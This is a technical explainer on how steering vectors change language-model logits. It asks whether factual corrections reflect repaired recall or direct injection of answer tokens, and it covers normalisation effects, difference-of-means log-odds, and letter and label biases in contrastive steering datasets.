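# Steering Vectors That Act as Direct Answer-Token Injections

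## Two ways a steering vector can correct a factual answer

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change its output without retraining. Researchers have used steering vectors to shift many kinds of behaviour. Some use them to correct wrong factual answers, but success there is harder to interpret than it looks.

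In a made-up example, a model completes the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", but answers "Canberra" after a researcher adds a steering vector. The vector may have raised the score of the token "Canberra" (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model outputs at each step). Or it may have changed how the model answers, so that the model now selects the capital instead of the largest city.

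Both explanations fit Australia, but they predict different answers for Turkey, where the largest city is Istanbul and the capital is Ankara. Suppose the unsteered model makes the same mistake there and answers "Istanbul". If the vector only makes "Canberra" more likely, the model will name Canberra as the capital of Turkey at high strength and still answer "Istanbul" at low strength. The vector won't make "Ankara" more likely at either strength. If the vector instead makes the model select capitals, the answer will change to "Ankara".

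An *answer-token injection* raises the scores of the same answer tokens whatever the prompt asks. A *prompt-dependent effect* raises the scores of different tokens depending on what the prompt asks. In a *repair*, the vector restores the step that had failed in the model's own retrieval of the fact, and the model gets the right answer as a result. This is a stronger claim than either of the others. A repair should produce a prompt-dependent effect, but that effect can also arise without a repair.

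*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports an experiment that deliberately produced something very close to an injection. Billa built a vector from the difference between 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London", then added it to the London prompts. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, then completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris" and placed Big Ben in the 16th arrondissement. The effect is easy to recognise because the vector turned right answers into wrong ones. If the model had started with a wrong answer about France, the same vector could have passed for a correction. It is less clear how much the vector carried besides the token. Some completions go on to mention France or the French government, but that may simply follow once "Paris" is in the text.

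### Where the vector goes in

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector of activations for each token position. This running sum is the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, through several attention heads that each have their own weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then computes an update from the contents of that one position. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

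$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention update and $m$ the MLP update. After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step converts logits into probabilities, and in the simplest setting the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

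Steering replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ the strength. Later layers may respond to the addition. But because layers only add to the residual stream, $\alpha v$ also remains in the sum that the unembedding converts to logits. Injection can therefore change the logits even if no later layer responds to $v$.

The commonest recipe for $v$ is the difference of means:

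$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position for prompt $x$, $P$ is a set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour, and $N$ is a contrasting set. With matched pairs, the formula equals the average of the pairwise differences, which Im and Li (2025) analyse in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They prove that no other fixed vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance, but note that it need not be the best vector for each individual example. This criterion measures only the distance between activations, so it does not distinguish whether the gap between the two sets consists of a way of answering or of one particular answer.

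Researchers build such vectors with different aims:

- A truthfulness vector should move the model toward true answers. *COMPASS* (2026), for example, estimates a "correctness direction" by contrasting questions that the model gets right with questions that it gets wrong.
- A correction vector should make the model check a false premise in a request before going along with it, which is the purpose of the one in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026). The "critique vector" of *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a related purpose, to help a model detect its own mistakes and recover from them.
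- A contrastive-activation vector should move the model from one side of a set of paired examples to the other, whatever the pairs are about.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) applies the contrastive method to facts on which a model's preferred answers differ between English and another language. It calls this "preference realignment rather than error correction", because the English answer need not be wrong. More work on factual steering could use the same caution. Vectors are named for what their makers wanted them to do, and a vector with any of these names could still work by injection.

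### How a model recalls a fact

To say that a vector repaired recall, we need an account of how recall works. The standard one comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, they studied about 1,200 queries in each of GPT-2 and GPT-J. Each query gives a subject and a relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by", and the next token is the answer. They found that the models recall the answer in three steps.

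1. *Subject enrichment.* Early layers write many attributes of the subject into the residual stream at its last token. For "Australia" these might include Canberra, Sydney and English. When the researchers cancelled the early MLP updates in GPT-2, the share of subject-related tokens in this representation fell by about 88 percent on average. Cancelling attention updates cost less than 30 percent.
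2. *Relation reaching the last position.* Information about what the prompt asks ("the capital of") moves to the final token, where the model will produce its answer. Blocking attention from that position to the non-subject tokens cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent.
3. *Attribute extraction.* In later layers, attention heads at the last position draw the requested attribute out of the subject representation. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the eventual answer as its top token. In the subject representation itself that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were doing more than passing along a token that already stood out.

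*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this general outline as the standard account. Later work has kept the outline but found most of the details to be more complicated.

Extraction is less selective than the third step suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured what individual components add to the logits, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found several mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some heads respond to the subject and promote its attributes whatever the relation. For example, one such head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads respond to the relation and promote many answers that fit it, largely regardless of the subject, such as a range of cities on a prompt about capitals. The correct answer gets the highest logit because it is the one token that both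 groups promote.

Where a model retrieves a fact also varies. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older experiments across model families. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, as Geva and colleagues would predict, but early attention contributed more in Qwen-based models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for over 80 percent of facts in both models, a second set of layers was also sufficient. They could not tell whether a model uses these alternative sets in an ordinary run.

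The layer at which a steering vector works may be the most useful clue to how it corrects an answer. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the last-position activation from one prompt into another and checked which prompt's answer the model gave. In four models, the relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the specific answer did. Agarwal then steered with difference vectors for relations and for specific answers. In middle layers, relation vectors had the intended effect in 62 to 77 percent of trials, and answer vectors in 1 to 25 percent. In late layers, answer vectors succeeded in 43 to 95 percent. Billa's Paris vector fits this pattern, since it worked at layer 13 of 16 in OLMo but had no effect at layer 8. There is therefore more reason to suspect that a vector injects the answer token directly if it gives "Canberra" only when added in late layers than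 if it works in middle ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Agarwal's relation vectors also kept much of their effect in late layers.

### Where recall can fail

Geva and colleagues examined only queries that the models answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) examines wrong answers and finds two faults: MLPs in lower layers fail to supply enough information about the subject, or attention heads in upper layers fail to extract the right attribute. Under the three-step account, a third fault could also occur between these two, if the relation reaches the last position in a less specific form, closer to "a well-known city in" than to "the capital of".

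"Sydney" could come from any of these, and which one it is affects how much a vector can do. If "Canberra" never entered the representation of Australia, a vector added afterwards at the last position cannot extract it from there, and a "Canberra" in the output very probably came from the vector itself. If "Canberra" was present but the heads selected "Sydney", a vector could in principle change the selection, and could do the same for Ankara. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) makes this second explanation more plausible. It studies facts whose right answer depends on the year in the prompt, and concludes that recalling them involves selecting among competing facts, whereas older work described recall as retrieving a single fixed association. Confusing a capital with a largest city looks like a similar failure of selection, though the study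 didn't test it.

### An answer of the right type

A third possibility is that the vector may push the model toward capital cities in general, and testing the Turkish prompt alone would not reveal this. If recall is additive, as Chughtai and colleagues argue, the subject "Australia" already supports both "Sydney" and "Canberra", with "Sydney" slightly ahead. A fixed push toward the names of all capitals then lifts "Canberra" past "Sydney". On the Turkish prompt, the same push lifts "Ankara" past "Istanbul", which makes the model appear to have learned to tell capitals from large cities.

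By the definitions above, this is still a broad injection, because the vector raises the same few hundred tokens on every prompt and the model's own information about the subject determines which of them ranks highest. The vector would favour "Ankara" just as strongly on a prompt that asks for the largest city in Turkey, where the correct answer is "Istanbul". Agarwal's relation vectors are open to a similar reading. When a prompt about the capital of France yields "French" under steering, the vector may have changed which relation the model applies, or it may have raised the names of languages in general, with the model's information about France then selecting "French". Raising tokens of the right type can be useful, and may even replace a contribution that the model's own relation heads failed to make, but it doesn't show that those heads have started working again.

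### Why the difference matters

A researcher who suspects that the model loads "Canberra" correctly but then extracts "Sydney" can't confirm this by building a vector to fix extraction and seeing the answer change. The vector may be injecting "Canberra" directly, which would correct the answer even if the fault lay in enrichment or in the relation. The same problem arises in model editing, which changes a fact by altering the weights. The best place to edit a fact is often not where other methods locate it, and Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by interrupting a necessary stage of the computation, wherever the knowledge may be stored.

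A correct answer token is also weak evidence that the facts around it are correct. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* prints a second answer to the question about Australia, which the small model gave after further training and without steering. The answer names Canberra but wrongly describes it as the largest city in Australia, on the northern coast, with over 3 million inhabitants. Scoring only the first answer token would have marked this answer correct.

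Somebody must already know the right answer to inject it, and a lookup table would then work as well and do less damage to other prompts. Correction vectors are attractive because of the promise in *Knowing but Not Correcting* that one stored vector will work on any input, with no need to know in advance which premises are false. A vector that injects "Canberra" can't do this, since it wouldn't correct even a false claim about the capital of Turkey.

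## How an added vector changes the output logits

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream whether $v$ injects "Canberra" or changes how the model selects a capital, but the addition reaches the logits differently in each case.

### From the addition to the logits

Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at the last token position, after layer $\ell$. From here on, $h$ stands for the residual stream that would have reached the end of the model at that position without steering. The layers after $\ell$ now receive a different input, so their outputs may change too. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream, the total change in those outputs is

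$$R = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left( F_k^{\text{steered}} - F_k^{\text{unsteered}} \right)$$

and the final state is $h + \alpha v + R$. A later layer may write something that cancels the vector, but that counts as part of $R$.

The model then normalises this state. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which divides the state by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. If $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $w_t$ is that row with each coordinate multiplied by its gain, the logit of $t$ is

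$$z_t(\alpha) = \frac{w_t \cdot (h + \alpha v + R)}{\rho(\alpha)}, \qquad \rho(\alpha) = \operatorname{rms}(h + \alpha v + R)$$

Multiplying this out separates the two routes:

$$z_t(\alpha) = \underbrace{\frac{\rho(0)}{\rho(\alpha)}\, z_t(0)}_{\text{old logit, rescaled}} + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha\, w_t \cdot v}{\rho(\alpha)}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{w_t \cdot R}{\rho(\alpha)}}_{\text{downstream effect}}$$

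*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also expresses the gap between two logits as a sum of contributions from the model's components, divided by a common scale. The scale is the same for every token, so it cannot change which token has the highest logit, but it does change the gaps between logits and therefore the probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose the unsteered logits on the Australian prompt are 12 for "Sydney" and 10.5 for "Canberra", and the vector's direct effect is −1 on "Sydney" and +3 on "Canberra". If the outputs of later layers don't change and the scale stays the same, the logits become 11 and 13.5, and the model answers "Canberra". The ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the gap between their logits, so "Sydney" goes from about 4.5 times as probable as "Canberra" to about one twelfth as probable. The vector shifts the gap by 4, and "Sydney" led by only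 1.5, so three-eighths of the strength would have made the two equally probable.

The same final logits could have come about with no direct effect, if later layers had contributed the −1 and the +3. They could also have come from a direct effect of +5 on "Canberra" and a downstream effect of −2. Later layers do sometimes oppose a direct effect in practice. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. A large direct effect may therefore accompany a small total effect, or even one of the opposite sign. Calculating $w_t \cdot v$ takes little compute because it needs only the vector and the model's weights. But as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, unembedding a vector cannot measure its indirect effect, so measuring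 that effect requires running the model.

### What the normalisation does to the existing logits

The example held the scale fixed. If the vector instead makes the final state 10 percent longer, every logit is divided by 1.1, which turns 11 and 13.5 into 10 and about 12.3. "Canberra" still has the higher logit, but its lead shrinks from 2.5 to about 2.3.

Ignoring the change of scale misstates each logit by 1 point or more, as much as the whole direct effect on "Sydney", but it misstates the gap by only about 0.2. Estimates of direct effects commonly freeze the scale at its old value, so they are more reliable for comparing candidate answers than for measuring the change in a single logit.

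Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They calculated each attention head's exact direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final state, normalising again, and recording the change in the correct token's logit. The frozen-scale estimate was off by 49 percent of the effect's average size. After they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the estimate matched the direct effect exactly.

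*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), an older study of how GPT-2 completes a range of years, seems more reassuring. It found that direct effects measured with the normalisation in place differed from the simpler projection only in magnitude. The two findings are compatible because the older study compared patterns across many year tokens, and a wrong scale distorts such a pattern much less than it distorts one logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) simplifies further by approximating the normalisation with a linear map, and its basic score omits even that map. This may be good enough for ranking attention heads, but it is a weak basis for saying that a vector's direct effect explains, say, 80 percent of a correction.

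In the extreme case where $v$ points in the same direction as $h$, the real logits don't change, because the normalisation removes the added length. A frozen-scale estimate still gives a direct effect on every token with a non-zero logit. *READ* (2026) makes this point about components that only rescale the residual stream, in a video model with a similar final step. In that model, between 32 and 44 percent of the usual readout direction lay along the stream itself, where a small change doesn't affect the logit.

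### A vector added after the last layer

If the researcher adds the vector after the last layer, no later layer can respond, so $R$ is zero and

$$z_t(\alpha) = \frac{\rho(0)\, z_t(0) + \alpha\, w_t \cdot v}{\rho(\alpha)}$$

The added term $\alpha\, w_t \cdot v$ does not depend on the prompt. Apart from the normalisation, the vector therefore changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, describe the simplest example, in which adding a token's own unembedding row to the last hidden state makes that token more likely.

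This explains the prediction about Turkey at low and high strength. Suppose the logits on the Turkish prompt are 12 for "Istanbul", 10.5 for "Ankara" and 2 for "Canberra", and that the vector, at the strength that corrected the Australian prompt, adds 3 to "Canberra" and nothing to the other two. "Canberra" then rises only to 5, and the model still answers "Istanbul". At a little over 3.3 times that strength, "Canberra" passes 12 and becomes the answer. "Ankara" never overtakes "Istanbul", because the vector changes neither logit.

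*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that real vectors behave like this at the last layer. Its steering vectors make a model call one tool instead of another. Their average cosine similarity with the difference between the output directions of the two tools' first tokens was modest: 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Yet at the last layer, the vectors were much less effective without their component along the output direction of the target tool's first token. A vector can apparently depend on its direct effect even when most of its length is in other directions.

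### Why a difference of means shifts logits by log-odds

So far $v$ could be any vector. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive the bonus each token's logit receives when $v$ is a difference of means. They use a simplified model that stores one vector $h_c$ for each context $c$ and turns it into logits with a matrix $W$. The model has no later layers or normalisation, so $v$ affects the logits only by the direct route. They also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

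The derivation takes three steps. Let $P$ and $N$ be the positive and negative prompt sets, with $q$ prompts in each.

1. Because $W$ is linear, the logit shift $Wv$ equals the average logits on $P$ minus the average logits on $N$.
2. A logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a number that is the same for every token in that context. So, up to a constant shared by all tokens, the shift for token $z$ is

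$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i)$$

3. The shared constant cancels when the model converts logits into probabilities. Steering therefore multiplies the probability of each token by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call $M(z)$ the token's log-odds, though it is strictly an average log ratio of probabilities. If a token has a probability of 20 percent after every positive prompt and 2 percent after every negative one, $M$ is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Steering at strength 1 then multiplies the ratio of that token's probability to the probability of any token with an $M$ of zero by ten, regardless of the new prompt.

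In this model, every difference-of-means vector adds a constant shift to the logits, including a vector built to improve truthfulness. This follows from leaving out the later layers, so it shows what the direct route contributes on its own, not that vectors in real models work by injection. Without the assumption of perfect learning, the same steps hold with the model's own probabilities in place of the data's.

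The best-known result of the paper concerns what happens as the strength grows. One might expect the probability of a favoured token to keep rising. Instead, most tokens follow a "bump": the probability rises to a single peak and then falls. The reason is visible in the derivative,

$$\frac{d\,p_z}{d\alpha} = p_z \left( M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha) \right)$$

where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains while its own $M$ is above the average. But steering keeps moving probability to tokens with a high $M$, so the average rises and eventually overtakes nearly every token. Only the tokens with the very highest $M$ rise throughout, and those with the very lowest fall throughout. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at a higher strength than the others do. A peak can also lie at a negative strength, in which case positive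 steering only lowers that token.

In the simplified model, which has no later layers, "Canberra" becomes more likely and then less likely as the strength increases. A curve with this shape therefore doesn't show by itself that later layers are responding to the vector. The peak also comes at different strengths for different prompts, even though the logit shift is identical.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven language models, from a one-layer GPT to models with 8 billion parameters, toward concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They found bumps in most cases, though none of the concepts was a factual answer. The log-odds account held less widely. The tokens that dominated under strong steering were generally those with extreme log-odds when steering was applied at the final layer, but generally not when it was applied at intermediate layers, as expected if $R$ makes a real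 contribution there.

### Very large strengths

For real transformers, the same paper proves a separate result, Proposition 4.1, about what happens when the strength grows without limit. As $\alpha$ increases, the logits approach

$$z_t \to \frac{w_t \cdot v}{\operatorname{rms}(v)}$$

Neither $h$ nor $R$ appears in this limit. The prompt's own contribution $h$ has a fixed size. $R$ is bounded as well, because each layer normalises its input before using it, so even an enormous addition can only produce an output of limited size. The term $\alpha v$ outgrows both, and the final normalisation then removes its length. (The paper uses $R$ for the whole output of the later layers under steering, where it stands here for the change in that output. Both are bounded, so the limit is the same.)

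As the steering strength $\alpha$ grows without bound, the output becomes independent of the prompt at any position where the researcher adds the same non-zero vector. At any finite strength the prompt still has some influence, and the proposition doesn't give the $\alpha$ needed to make that influence small. In the experiments, the model's average prediction error levelled off at large strengths, as the proposition implies.

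The result applies to every fixed vector, including one that repairs recall at moderate strength. If a vector produces the same token on every prompt at very high strength, this shows which tokens it favours directly, but not how it corrected the answer at moderate strength. A test run only at extreme strengths would therefore make every vector look like an injection. In the simplified model, steering always increases the average prediction error, and for small strengths the increase grows with the square of $\alpha$.

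### Route and prompt-dependence are separate questions

An effect can be direct or downstream, and either kind can change with the prompt or stay the same. A direct effect is therefore not always an injection, and a downstream effect does not always involve the model's own recall. The table shows invented logit changes for each combination. It assumes unsteered logits of 12 for "Istanbul" and 10.5 for "Ankara" on the Turkish prompt, to match "Sydney" and "Canberra" on the Australian one.

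| Route | Across prompts | Change on the Australian prompt | Change on the Turkish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Constant | Canberra +3, Sydney −1 | Canberra +3, Sydney −1 |
| Downstream | Constant | Canberra +3, Sydney −1 | Canberra +3, Sydney −1 |
| Downstream | Prompt-dependent | Canberra +3, Sydney −1 | Ankara +3, Istanbul −1 |
| Direct | Prompt-dependent | Sydney +1.3, Canberra +1.2 | Istanbul +1.3, Ankara +1.2 |

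A vector added after the last layer has a direct and constant effect on the logits, and Lee and colleagues' unembedding row is the purest example.

A vector can have a constant downstream effect if a later component responds to it by writing the same thing every time. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) shows that attention heads can do this. The vector's own contribution through the part of a head that determines what it copies has a fixed direction, and only its size varies with the input. If that direction favours "Canberra", the contribution will favour "Canberra" on the Turkish prompt too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that in a Qwen maths model, trained vectors added at most layers produced similar shifts at the unembedding, while a vector added at the last layer produced a quite different one (a cosine similarity of about 0.21 with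 the rest). That comparison is between layers, so it only suggests that the shift is also similar between prompts. For facts, the most plausible case of a constant downstream effect is a vector that activates the relation heads described by Chughtai and colleagues.

Supporters of correction vectors hope for an effect that is downstream and prompt-dependent, where the vector changes which attribute later layers extract and the subject in the prompt determines the answer token. Researchers build *function vectors* for this purpose from worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. A function vector should make the model perform the task on countries not in the examples. Agarwal's relation vectors in middle layers may work this way, subject to the doubt already raised about answers of the right type.

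The remaining combination, direct and prompt-dependent, is possible for a fixed vector only with normalisation, and then only in a limited form. Suppose a vector favours no token but shortens the final state by 10 percent. Normalisation then widens all the gaps between logits, and the model becomes more confident in whichever token was already ahead, "Sydney" on one prompt and "Istanbul" on the other. Language models contain components that act in roughly this way. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with an average made the model's predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without normalisation. A vector of this kind cannot correct an answer, because scaling all the gaps by the same factor never changes which token comes first.

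A vector with no direct effect on the "Canberra" logit may still make the model answer "Canberra" on every prompt, so measuring the direct effect is not enough to determine whether a vector injects an answer. Comparing answers across prompts is also not enough to determine whether the vector acts on the logits directly, because a constant logit shift can lead to different answers on different prompts, as the push toward the names of all capitals does.

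### Vectors added at earlier positions

This analysis assumes that the researcher adds the vector at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Some researchers add it elsewhere, for example at the token "Australia", to influence how the model represents the subject. A vector added there stays in that token's residual stream, so the final state at the answer position is $h + R$, with no $\alpha v$ term. The model computes the answer's logits from that final state alone, so the vector directly changes only the prediction of the token after "Australia", which the prompt already supplies.

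The vector can still influence the answer, because attention heads at the last position read from earlier ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes steering the prompt as modifying representations that later tokens attend to. The whole effect on the answer must therefore pass through attention in some layer after the addition. If the researcher adds the vector at "Australia" after the last layer, no later attention layer can carry it to the last position, so the answer doesn't change. Proposition 4.1 doesn't apply, since it requires a non-zero vector at every position, including the last.

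The absence of a direct route to the logits rules out only the simplest form of injection. A vector can also write "Canberra" into the subject representation for the extraction heads to copy, and they may copy it just as readily when the researcher adds the same vector at "Turkey". The effect then passes entirely through downstream components, including the model's own extraction step, but the answer still comes from the vector.

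Many studies steer every position in the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues do in their main experiments, so the vector can affect the logits both directly and through downstream computation. If steering continues while the model writes, the vector also directly affects each new token. Later text may also simply follow from the first steered token, as with Billa's Paris vector, so the logits at the first answer token show the vector's effect most clearly.

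## How answer tokens enter the vector when it is built

A difference of means tends to favour any token that is more likely after the positive prompts than after the negative ones. Before running the model, a researcher can therefore do a first check by reading the training pairs for answers that appear on only one side. Billa's vector clearly fails this check, because every positive answer is "Paris" and every negative one is "London". The answer tokens are harder to notice in other recipes, where they are option letters, label words or stock phrases.

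### Answer letters

*Contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds its vector from multiple-choice questions. Each question has two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour the researcher wants. The researcher appends the letter of the wanted option to one copy of the prompt and the other letter to a second copy, records the residual stream at the letter in both, and averages the differences over all questions.

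The two copies differ in a single token, and that token is an answer. To keep it out of the vector, researchers randomise which letter marks the wanted option. Suppose the behaviour contributes an average difference $b$, the two letters contribute $l_A$ and $l_B$, and (A) is the wanted option in a fraction $p$ of the questions. Then

$$v = b + (2p - 1)(l_A - l_B)$$

With an equal split, $p$ is one half and the letters cancel, provided that the contributions add and the letter difference is the same on every question. If the difference varies between questions, the two halves of the training set can leave a remainder. Assigning letters by coin flip also leaves one. With 400 questions, $2p - 1$ is typically about 0.05 away from zero, and 5 percent of a large letter difference may not be small compared with $b$. A remainder may not matter, however, because the model has just *read* the letter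 at this position, and the trace of having read "A" need not make it output "A".

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested how well balancing works by steering Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of which contain questions about traits such as power-seeking or political views. Some datasets have "Yes" and "No" as the two options, so the researchers balanced those words as well as the letters. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit of the wanted letter minus the logit of the other, and fitted a line to this difference against strength. The slope is the *steerability*, and a negative slope means the vector moves the model away from the wanted answer.

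Earlier work mostly looked at averages over a dataset. Tan and colleagues also calculated the slope for each question and found wide variation. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, although the vector came from other questions in the same dataset. Where steering worked poorly, the slopes often fell into two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero.

Models were generally easier to steer toward the wanted answer when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". The answer's letter also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied, with (A) easier to steer toward in one dataset and (B) in another. These two biases explained much of the variance in steerability between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

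A letter effect produces two clusters of questions. Suppose that each unit of strength raises the wanted option by 0.6 over the other option, and also raises "A" by 0.8 over "B". The slope is then 1.4 on questions where (A) is the wanted option and −0.2 where (B) is. The average over a balanced test set is 0.6, so the vector looks moderately effective even though it shifts answers the wrong way on half of the questions. Anyone with results for individual questions can calculate the letter effect as half the difference between the two slopes.

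Such a difference doesn't prove that the vector itself contains a letter, because later layers may respond to the vector more strongly when the wanted option is (B). Tan and colleagues call this difference a *steerability bias*. Researchers can correct for a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which changes the logits before steering, but the same correction doesn't help with a steerability bias, which changes how far steering moves the logits.

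The vectors often still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or added an instruction to the user's message. Across datasets, steerability before and after these changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This is good evidence that the vectors tolerate new wording, but it does little to rule out a letter effect, because the changed prompts still asked for "A" or "B". Llama and Qwen also tended to be steerable on the same datasets (a correlation of 0.77), which is a reason to suspect the training pairs when a vector behaves oddly.

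Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar problem on 36 datasets in Llama 2. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent in individual datasets. They also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. In some, they left off the answer letter, used instructions or worked examples to create the contrast, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They worked about equally well on average, but every version steered a considerable share of the questions the wrong way.

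Removing the letter from the training prompt therefore seems to do little harm, at least in this model, but it doesn't make steering reliable. Braun and colleagues had more success predicting reliability from the training activations. Steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the same experiments, concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many of these behaviours. That explanation doesn't involve answer tokens, so a high share of questions that steering shifts the wrong way is a reason to look for a letter effect but doesn't establish one.

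Activations can carry information about an answer letter well before it appears in the text. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, studied models that write multiple-choice questions. Using activations from the question, before the model had written any options, a small classifier predicted the letter of the correct answer better than chance. They then subtracted the average activation for questions with the answer A from the average for those with the answer B, and added the result near the end of the question in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Among 200 questions whose answer had been A, it became B in just over 22 percent at the best layer. Some of this modest effect may come from disturbing the text, since a model that writes new options will sometimes put the answer at B anyway. The classifier result matters more here, because it means that activations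 recorded before the answer may still contain information about it.

### Label words

Researchers often build truth vectors from statements that a model marks with "Yes" or "No". In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models to either support or refute each statement. They recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token and subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. They kept only statements for which the model gave the instructed label every time.

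For the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the true response is "Yes", so the difference contains "Yes" minus "No". For "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the true response is "No", so the difference contains "No" minus "Yes". These label-word differences cancel only when the average includes equal numbers of true and false statements. If 70 percent of the statements are false, the average keeps 40 percent of the "No" minus "Yes" difference, in addition to anything it contains about truth.

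To check that their directions affect the output, Adarsh and colleagues built average truth vectors from 80 percent of the statements and steered the models on the other 20 percent. In Mistral, SmolLM and Llama, steering switched at least 98 percent of the labels in every test but one, in which it switched 71 percent. In Qwen, it switched between 11 and 100 percent, depending on the dataset. Each result is for the layer and strength that switched the most labels.

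To turn true responses into false ones, a vector must change "Yes" to "No" on true statements and "No" to "Yes" on false ones. A simple push toward "No" makes only the first change, but it could still produce such figures by switching nearly every label in a test set of mostly true statements. Researchers should therefore count the switches in each direction separately, with the vector's sign and strength held fixed.

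A more demanding control reverses what the labels mean. The new instruction tells the model to answer "Yes" if the statement is false and "No" if it is true. For the true statement about Canberra, the two explanations then predict different answers:

| Instruction | Without steering | If the vector makes the model treat the statement as false | If the vector raises "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means true | Yes | No | No |
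| "Yes" means false | No | Yes | No |

Under the usual instruction, a vector that affects the model's judgement and one that directly promotes "No" both turn "Yes" into "No". Under the reversed instruction, only the first changes the answer. This control is informative only if the unsteered model can follow the reversed instruction, which small models may fail to do. A real truth vector can also fail the test if the researcher adds it at a layer after the model has turned its judgement into a word, so trying several layers helps. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "correct" and "incorrect" is easier for the model, but a vector that favours negative words in general would pass that test.

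Even a vector that passes the reversal test has only changed how the model evaluates a statement that already contains the answer. To complete "The capital of Australia is", the model has to produce "Canberra" itself.

### Stock phrases

Free-form answers need no letters or labels, but a stock phrase can have the same effect. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, scores an answer as true if it contains nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a vector that replaces "Sydney" with this phrase improves the truthfulness score without making "Canberra" any more likely.

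Answer tokens can enter the vector through the training pairs. If the true answers are more often noncommittal than the false ones, a vector computed as a difference of means will include the wording of noncommittal answers. It may then make the model more cautious on every question, including those it would have answered correctly.

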